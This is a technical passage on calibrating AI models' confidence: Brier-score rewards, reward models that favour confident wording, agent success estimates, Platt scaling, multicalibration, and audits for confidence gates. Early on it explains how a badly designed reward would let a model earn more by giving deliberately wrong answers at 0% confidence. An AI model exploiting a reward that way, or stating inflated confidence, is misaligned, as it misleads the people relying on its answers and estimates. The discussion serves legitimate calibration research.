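A proper scoring rule tests the whole scale. It is a way of scoring confidence under which the best policy is always to report the true probability. Not every sensible-looking rule qualifies. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and reports confidence $q$. If the penalty is the plain distance between $q$ and the outcome (1 or 0), the expected penalty is

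$$0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$$

which is lowest at $q = 100\%$, so this rule encourages exaggeration. With squared distance, as in the Brier score, the expected penalty is $(q-0.7)^2 + 0.21$, which is lowest at 70%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the Brier score into reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as exam grading does. They subtract the squared error of the model's stated confidence:

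$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong one with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the model reports its true chance of being right, and the first term grows with that chance. So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true chance of being right as its confidence.

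Both parts of the reward are necessary. A model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it fails here because its penalties have no upper limit. With natural logarithms, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The model would therefore earn more by giving wrong answers whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

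Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and graduate-level science.

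| Training | Accuracy, same task | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, new tasks | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 54% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 54% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The second row is the best experimental evidence that right-or-wrong grading causes overconfidence. In that row, ECE equals the failure rate on both kinds of task, as it would for a model that always claimed certainty. Such a model is overconfident in each domain by exactly its failure rate there, so right-or-wrong grading alone can produce large differences between domains, even though the training treats every domain the same.

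The Brier term nearly eliminated calibration error on the training task and barely reduced accuracy. On new tasks, the ECE was 0.21, half the untrained model's error but still too large for most confidence gates. The method's advantage over a separate classifier also depended on the subject. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, both methods had an ECE of 0.10 in that subject, but the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

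Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the same reward to the confidence a model expresses while still reasoning.

Even after this training, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures also arise because training grades each output separately, without checking whether related outputs are consistent. They propose rewarding consistency across related questions, which often needs no answer key and so would help in domains with few known outcomes. Because a model can be consistently wrong,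 they would combine this reward with ordinary training on correct answers.

### Low calibration error without better ranking

The Brier score can also guide ordinary fine-tuning. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, used it on models that answer questions about medical images, where some earlier fine-tuning had damaged calibration. They had the model answer each training question ten times and used the share of correct answers as the target for its confidence. They repeated this with the image blacked out or the wrong options replaced, so that the model would learn to lower its confidence when it had less evidence. Another term in the training loss pulled confidence toward 50% unless the data supported a different value.

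| MedGemma 4B | Accuracy after training | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training collection | 81% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| New collection, medium difficulty | 46% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| New collection, very hard | 23% | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

On the training collection, ECE rose slightly, but confidence became far better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A rival method that averages answers to several prompts had an ECE of 0.05 on the same collection but an AUROC of 0.69. Senoglu and colleagues explain that such methods move confidence toward the average accuracy, which lowers ECE without showing which answers are wrong.

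Their own method has this problem on the very hard collection. ECE fell by almost three-quarters, but AUROC stayed at chance. The Brier score was 0.257, slightly worse than reporting 50% for every answer. The pull toward 50% probably accounts for much of the drop in ECE, since it reduces confidence on any collection where a model is badly overconfident.

### Preference training and a confident tone

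Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that sound confident, this training can make the language model overconfident.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on two copies of the same answer, adding a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence, whether people had originally preferred or rejected the answer. The copies were otherwise identical, so answer quality can't explain the difference in reward.

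They tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

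Here $s$ is stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores a point below average loses 0.8.

This reward is linear in $s$, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. A model that expects an above-average score does best to state 100%, and one that expects a below-average score does best to state 0%. The reward model also scores how good an answer seems, which may differ from whether it is right. The advantage of both corrections is that they don't need an answer key.

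The table gives results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. The second correction is the one in the formula.

| | Science trivia | Common sense | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after ordinary preference training | 91% | 76% | 11% |
| ECE before preference training | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| ECE after ordinary preference training | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| ECE with corrected reward model | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
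| ECE with adjusted reward | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Both corrections reduced ECE on all three sets but did little to adjust confidence for difficulty. With the adjusted reward, the model still had roughly 90% confidence on the hard set, whose math problems it got right 10% of the time. AUROC rose on some sets and fell on others, and mostly stayed between 0.5 and 0.6.

Ordinary preference training also lowered ECE on the two easier sets, but it could still cause overconfidence. On common-sense questions, accuracy rose by almost 5 points, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if a model becomes slightly more confident. The experiment with identical answers is therefore better evidence about the cause than the change in ECE.

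### Training agents on the outcome of a whole job

All of these methods score confidence in a single answer. Hathidara instead trained an agent's confidence against the outcome of a whole task. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent attempted each simulated household task six times, and at every step it stated its chance of eventually succeeding. After each attempt, a Brier reward scored all of these estimates against the final result. Extra terms in the reward discouraged the agent from always giving the same estimate or defaulting to the extremes.

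Training with four versions of the reward lowered ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without reducing the share of tasks the agent completed. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts went on longer. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054.

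The agent learned more than its average success rate. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then tested separately how well the agents could predict which tasks they would succeed at and which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. The trained agents recognized difficult tasks earlier. At the first step, before any feedback, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. For attempts at the same task, the early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after, with no reliable improvement. Only 15 to 20 tasks in each version had both successes and failures, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

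In a second simulated environment, the agent did get better at telling attempts apart in the first three steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full job. For now, this kind of training seems more useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent than when to abandon an attempt.

### Recalibrating a finished model

Most teams can't retrain the model they use, but they can adjust its confidence to better match its accuracy if they have a set of tasks with known outcomes. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) compares four standard methods (temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression), all of which change the model's confidence without changing its answers.

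Platt scaling fits a curve with two adjustable numbers. In the form that suits probabilities, it is

$$\operatorname{logit}(c') = A + B \operatorname{logit}(c), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $c$ is the original confidence and $c'$ the corrected one. $A$ moves all confidence up or down. $B$ spreads the values apart if it is above 1 and squeezes them together if it is between 0 and 1.

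Suppose a team checks a coding agent's past patches and finds that 75% worked when the agent's confidence was 95%, and 50% worked when it was 70%. The logits of the two confidence levels are 2.94 and 0.85, and the logits of the matching success rates are 1.10 and 0. The curve through both points has $B = 1.10/2.10 = 0.52$ and $A = -0.44$.

| Reported confidence | 50% | 70% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
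| Corrected confidence | 39% | 50% | 57% | 75% | 88% |

If the right threshold is 75%, the team should merge only patches with at least 95% reported confidence. With more than two confidence levels, a computer finds the $A$ and $B$ that best fit all the outcomes.

A curve of this kind can also reduce the hard–easy effect. On LifeEval, confidence changed too little with difficulty, and a $B$ of about 2 would make it vary more. The curve works only if the model's confidence already varies, and it can't improve how that confidence ranks tasks.

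### Why one curve isn't enough for several domains

A single recalibration curve gives every answer reported at 80% confidence the same corrected value. It would not help the earlier model, which reports 80% confidence on both database queries and tax questions, because that model's pooled accuracy is also 80%. Separate curves for each domain would raise its confidence on queries and lower it on tax questions. Per-domain curves can therefore improve discrimination between domains, even though each curve preserves the order of confidence values within its own domain.

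Calibration can vary by language, which is one of the easiest domains to recognize. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3 was calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. The study's remedy is to estimate confidence from earlier layers of the network, chosen separately for each language.

Separate curves become awkward when domains overlap. A tax question may be in Spanish and require arithmetic, so it could belong to three domains with three different corrections. Multicalibration requires a single corrected number that is calibrated in every group at once:

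$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p,\; \text{task in } G) = p$$

for every group $G$ on a chosen list and every confidence level $p$. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea for predictions about people, such as whether they will repay a loan, and proved that a predictor can achieve it approximately for any list of large groups.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied it to language models. The basic procedure works as follows:

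1. Round confidence to a fixed set of levels, such as every 10%.
2. For each combination of group and level, compare confidence with the share of right answers.
3. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by how many answers it contains, and move its confidence to the observed share.
4. Repeat until every remaining gap is within a chosen tolerance.

The corrections must be repeated because adjusting confidence on Spanish questions also changes it on some tax questions. Apart from rounding, each correction lowers the Brier score on the data used for fitting, so the process has to end.

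The guarantee holds only if someone lists the groups and can identify them before knowing whether the answer is right. The fitting data must also resemble the tasks that the model will face later, and Detommaso and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't hold for prompts written to fool the model. It is also much weaker for small groups. The usual definition allows an average squared error of $\alpha$ divided by the group's share of all tasks. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, the typical error can be 4 or 5 points for a group with half of the tasks and 32 points for a group with 1% of them.

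### How much multicalibration has added in practice

Detommaso and colleagues compared several corrections on six question sets, averaging over four older models. A single correction curve for all questions removed most of the error. The best version of multicalibration lowered the Brier score by at most another 0.004. The basic version did worse than the single curve on all six sets because it overfitted, correcting for chance results in small groups.

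They also measured calibration by topic on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. For law, the typical calibration error (the square root of the published squared error) was 36 points before correction, 10 after correction with a single curve and 9 after multicalibration. For security, the figures were 39, 19 and 15. However, the groups used for multicalibration came from a model's yes-or-no answers to questions about each prompt, not from the topic labels. Groups based directly on topic might have helped more.

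*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites similar results from outside language models. On some benchmarks, ordinary calibration methods produced better multicalibration than setting data aside for a separate correction step.

A more recent trial found larger gains. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) corrected confidence scores for answers from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They grouped answers by topic and by features of the reasoning the model wrote before answering, such as whether it expressed doubt or considered several plausible answers. The table gives Brier scores on new questions.

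| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One correction for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The single correction again accounted for between 65% and 86% of the total improvement. Grouping by topic helped on every set, but on three of the four, reasoning groups helped more, and adding topics to them brought almost no further improvement.

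For example, computer-security answers with 70% to 80% confidence looked well calibrated after correction by topic, with average confidence of 76% and accuracy of 75%. But accuracy was only 50% when the reasoning included several plausible answers, and 91% for the rest. The example covers fewer than 100 answers, but the 41-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

Reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics, even though the correction didn't use topic labels. This fits the earlier evidence that many domain errors are errors in judging difficulty. If doubt in the reasoning shows which answers are likely to be wrong, knowing the topic adds less information. PopQA is the exception, so topic can still matter.

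The table below compares the main corrections. Prompts that ask a model to look for bugs, or to state its confidence before answering, belong mostly in the first column, while fine-tuning for escalation improves how a model uses its probability estimates but not their accuracy.

| Correction | Overall bias | Bias by domain | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier term in the training reward | Large reduction | Large errors remain on new tasks | Improves |
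| Corrected reward model | Some reduction | Hard tasks still badly overconfident | Little change |
| Training on whole-job outcomes | Large reduction | Not tested across domains | Improves between tasks more than between attempts |
| One Platt curve | Fixes most of it | Can't separate domains | No change |
| One curve per domain | Fixes most of it | Fixes it with enough outcomes | Improves between domains |
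| Multicalibration | Fixes most of it | Fixes it for large, listed groups | Improves if groups differ in accuracy |

### Too few outcomes, or outdated ones

Correcting a model's calibration in a domain requires outcomes from that domain. A team that fits a separate calibration curve to only a few outcomes may replace the model's actual miscalibration with random error.

A compromise is to combine the domain's result with the overall average, as Moore and Healy's student combined her gut feeling with her prior expectation. Suppose an agent is overconfident by 10 points on average, and its true overconfidence varies between languages with a standard deviation of 10 points. On 25 Rust patches, it appears to be 30 points overconfident, with a standard error of about 8 points. The Rust result should then get a weight of $10^2/(10^2 + 8^2)$, or 61%, which gives an estimate of 22 points. The same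 result from 100 patches would get a weight of 86%, which raises the estimate to 27 points.

A new domain has no recorded outcomes for fitting a correction. Fedorova and colleagues found that corrections based on reasoning transferred fairly well between question sets, but each worked best on the set used to fit it. A team can recognize the first COBOL patch as unfamiliar and escalate it. Other changes are harder to notice, such as medical questions with the right answer missing, which made GPT-5 badly overconfident.

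Corrections also need to be rechecked when a provider updates the model, because the old calibration curve may not fit the new version. A team can prepare by saving a few hundred tasks with reliable tests, running each new version on them, and refitting the curve before using it to gate the model's actions. The tasks have to stay private, or a later model may have seen the answers in training. The team also has to replace them regularly as its work changes.

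### Outcomes from only one side of the gate

A confidence gate affects which outcomes its owner sees. The team may find out that a patch the agent merged has failed. But if the agent escalates, an engineer may write a different patch, and then nobody learns whether the agent's version would have worked.

This one-sided feedback makes underconfidence harder to correct than overconfidence. Suppose a team sets its threshold at 75%, lets the agent do 20 tasks in each new domain, and uses the observed success rate as the agent's confidence there. In a domain where the true rate is 80%, the agent has a 20% chance of getting fewer than 15 right. It then falls below the threshold and escalates everything, so there are no new outcomes to show that it was unlucky. In a domain where the true rate is 70%, the agent has a 42% chance of passing, but it then keeps acting, and its failures accumulate until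 the team notices and has it escalate those tasks too.

Because of the missing outcomes, the correction curve is also fitted only to high-confidence tasks and has to be extrapolated to lower confidence. The team would need outcomes from that range if errors became less harmful and it wanted to lower the threshold.

Even for accepted tasks, the recorded outcome can be wrong. A patch with a hidden security flaw counts as a success until someone finds the flaw, so accuracy above the threshold may look better than it is.

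Random audits address both problems. The team fully reviews a random sample of accepted tasks and grades the agent's proposed answers on a random sample of escalated ones. The agent doesn't have to act on the escalated tasks, so auditing them takes reviewer time but adds no risk. The reviewer shouldn't see the agent's confidence, because it could influence the grade.

Suppose a team makes 50 decisions a day, of which the agent handles 30 alone and escalates 20. Reviewing 10% of the accepted patches, at half an hour each, takes an hour and a half a day. The engineers already look at the escalated patches, so they only have to record whether the agent's version would have worked. After 50 days, the team has audit results for 150 accepted patches and 1,000 escalated ones.

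These samples need different weights. If 85% of the accepted patches and 55% of the escalated ones were right, pooling the records without weights would give an accuracy of 59%. The team audited only one in ten accepted patches, so counting each audited one ten times gives the true figure of 73%.

With 150 audits, chance moves the measured accuracy of accepted patches by about 3 points, so the audits can detect a serious overall bias. If they are split evenly across ten programming languages, each language gets 15 audits, and chance moves its measured accuracy by about 9 points. A team that cares about differences between domains should therefore audit more heavily in new domains and in those near the threshold. It also needs careful reviewers, since someone who approves almost everything would make the agent look better calibrated than it is.
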